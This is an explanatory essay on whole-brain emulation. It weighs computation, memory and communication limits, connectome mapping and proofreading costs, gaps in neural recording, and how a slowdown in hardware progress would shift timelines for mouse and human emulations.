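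Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues produced the mouse simulation, which they describe in a paper that the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced in November 2025. The model tracks the flow of ions and the changing voltage in many compartments of each neuron, according to the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

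This run gives a rough check on the 2008 roadmap. The program did an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and ran about 32 times slower than real time, so running in real time would take 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling that from 9 million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a fifth of the roadmap's 10²² for an electrophysiological simulation. This probably overestimates the computation needed, because about 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and simple.

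The mouse model cannot learn, because its connections do not change with experience. It also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but says that making such a model realistic would take far more experimental data. These simulations are therefore weak evidence about how close anyone is to an emulation, even though they are good evidence about what computers can run.

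### Memory and communication between chips

A brain simulation does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory or communication can limit it long before FLOP/s do. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory. About 4,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do the arithmetic at their peak 16-bit speed. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 3,500 to 10,400 of them.

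Reading that memory fast enough is harder still. With 10,000 updates a second, and only one 32-bit number to read for each, 100 trillion synapses require

10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second

A GB300 can read 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so this would take 500,000 chips, 125 times as many as the arithmetic.

An event-driven simulation avoids most of this reading and most of the arithmetic. Human neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. If a neuron fires four times a second, the program reads each of its synapses 4 times in that second instead of 10,000. Memory capacity then replaces bandwidth as the tightest limit, because the chips still have to hold every synapse, including the idle ones.

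*CerebroSim* saves memory by recalculating most of its connections from a fixed sequence of random numbers whenever they are needed, instead of storing them. This works because the wiring is artificial. An emulation of a particular person would have to store that person's actual connections, since no short formula would reproduce them.

Chips also have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. In *CerebroSim*, the average message is 357 bytes, while network links usually need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to reach full speed. Sent separately, the messages would use only about 4% of the network's capacity, so the program bundles those going the same way. Signals also take time to travel through a real brain, so a simulated pulse has 76 time steps on average before it must arrive. The program can send it while the processors work on something else.

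Even with these improvements, *CerebroSim* sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1.1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The mouse simulation ran at about 1.8% of the speed that its share of Fugaku reaches on a standard benchmark.

Forecasts in FLOP/s usually assume that a program can use all of a machine's peak speed. If it uses only 1%, the machine has to be 100 times as fast as the forecast assumes. Computation per dollar takes 12 years to grow a hundredfold at the recent rate, and 20 or 32 years at the slower rates of tenfold every 10 or 16 years. Better software could shorten this delay without any progress in chips.

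The peak speeds of AI chips are particularly hard to reach in brain simulation. Most of an H100's speed comes from tensor cores, which multiply full blocks of numbers, whereas the connections in a brain are sparse and irregular. A program that could use only the ordinary 32-bit circuits would get about a fifteenth of the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

Bandwidth between chips has fallen behind arithmetic speed even faster than memory bandwidth has. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, bandwidth between chips grows 1.4-fold every two years, while peak arithmetic speed triples. Sandberg assumed in his model that there would be enough memory many years before there was enough processing power, but there may be enough processing power first.

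### Mapping the wiring

The largest complete wiring map, or connectome, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. *CerebroSim* has about 500,000 times as many. For mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain's volume, with about 120,000 neurons. People have fully checked only about 2% of them. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and its first release included only 104 fully checked neurons.

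Researchers make a map by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. A person has to fix the places where the software split one neuron into pieces or joined two together, which is called proofreading.

Proofreading has been the main expense. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated the cost of a whole mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The project would have taken up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, give a much lower proofreading cost of upwards of $1 billion. For 70 million neurons, $1 billion is about $14 per neuron, and the Wellcome range is $100 to $300. Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, so both totals depend on proofreading becoming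 much cheaper.

New methods may achieve that. PATHFINDER, Google's AI system for tracing neurons, raised proofreading speed 84-fold in tests, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, a whole mouse brain would take 6.7 million hours, or $67 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost. Researchers can also swell the tissue to many times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can show the connections. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins.

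Schons expects these methods together to make a full mouse brain map possible in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map will cost in the low hundreds of millions. Nobody has yet used the methods on a whole mouse brain. For a human brain, he multiplies by about 1,000, which gives roughly $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one.

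Even if proofreading became cheap, the physical work of imaging the brain would remain. One US project planned to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A human brain is about 2,700 times as large, so it would take more than 100,000. The human brain images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (billion terabytes), compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025, though compression could shrink them by a factor of up to 128.

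### The missing recordings

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers set these parameters by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its behavior matches the recordings. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its wiring has been public since 1986. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons. Yet the best models reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours, such as its zigzag crawl. The best recordings of its neural activity cover about half of its neurons, and fewer than a third when it moves freely.

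Signals in the worm also often spread differently from what its wiring predicts, because some travel as chemicals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues found this by stimulating neurons one at a time and measuring the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. These problems remain unsolved after four decades of cheaper computing, which is the strongest evidence that hardware isn't the main obstacle.

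Shiu and colleagues got more encouraging results with a model of the fruit fly's brain. They built it from the wiring of about 127,000 neurons and a prediction of which ones excite or inhibit their targets, and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons were silent unless stimulated, and it did not learn, so these results cover a small part of what a fly's brain does.

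Recording is much further behind for mammals. The largest recordings in mice measure about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every 8.5 years. At that rate, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in 33 years and a human one in 59.

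Even those dates are probably too early. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record a human brain completely. They propose learning the link between structure and activity in small animals and using it to infer the parameters of larger brains. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength, but no one has shown that it works for a whole brain.

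### How much computation does a brain need?

Joe Carlsmith used several methods in 2020 to estimate the computation needed to match a brain's abilities. One was to count the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a pulse about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If each pulse takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second under the Landauer limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

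Matching what a brain can do requires less than emulating it. A program can match the brain at a task using any method that works, while an emulation has to produce the same behaviour through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

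An emulation could also do everything the original brain does, so it needs at least as much computation as the most efficient program that can do the same, and possibly far more.

Uncertainty about the FLOP/s required could shift the date by as many years as a slowdown, or more. At the recent rate of tenfold every 5.8 years, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans 23 years of progress. The roadmap's range for emulation, from 10¹⁸ for a spiking network to 10²⁵ if the chemistry inside each neuron matters, spans 41 years. Slowing to tenfold every 10 years would delay affordable hardware for a spiking network by about 3.6 years. Underestimating the required FLOP/s by a factor of four would cause about the same delay.

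### When a slowdown would matter

People who think data is the main constraint expect hardware to be ready in time. Schons guesses that a convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, although he allows for ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years. His budget is hard to reconcile with his estimate of $100 billion for the first human wiring map.

The hardware could fit within that budget even after a slowdown. At the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, 10²² FLOP/s would cost about $114 billion. The table shows what it would cost in 2048 if the program used all of the chips' peak speed, or only 1% of it:

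| Growth in computation per dollar | Cost in 2048 at full use | Cost in 2048 at 1% use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold every 5.8 years | $18 million | $1.8 billion |
| Tenfold every 10 years | $700 million | $70 billion |
| Tenfold every 16 years | $5 billion | $480 billion |

Hardware in full use would cost less than mapping the brain at any of the three rates, but at 1% use, a slowdown would make it cost as much as the map or several times more. The case that hardware is the main constraint is therefore strongest if an emulation needs electrophysiological detail and software doesn't improve much. The case is weak if a spiking network is enough, because that needs a ten-thousandth of the computation.

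Cheaper computing could also speed up the research behind brain simulation. Researchers have to run a model many times to fit its parameters, and tracing neurons with AI takes computation too. This effect could be important, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable estimate of what fitting a large model would cost, so it is hard to include in a forecast.

Some people hope that emulations will help with the transition to advanced AI, for example by providing many copies of a trusted person to oversee AI systems. Sceptics expect AI that can do most human work to arrive first. Such AI could automate the proofreading and design better experiments, but someone would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the method on animals, which takes months or years however fast computers become. Schons, who began studying emulation because of the risks from AI, has become less sure that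 emulation could help, given how fast AI is developing.

The price of computing would matter more once an emulation existed. Schons estimates that even a simple human-scale model needs about 20,000 graphics chips. Renting that many H100s at the March 2026 price would cost $47,000 an hour, about 470 times the $100 an hour paid to the worker in the earlier comparisons. Closing that gap would take 15 years if computation per dollar kept improving at the recent rate, and 27 or 43 years at the slower rates. A slowdown could therefore delay the everyday use of emulations by decades, even if it didn't delay the first one.
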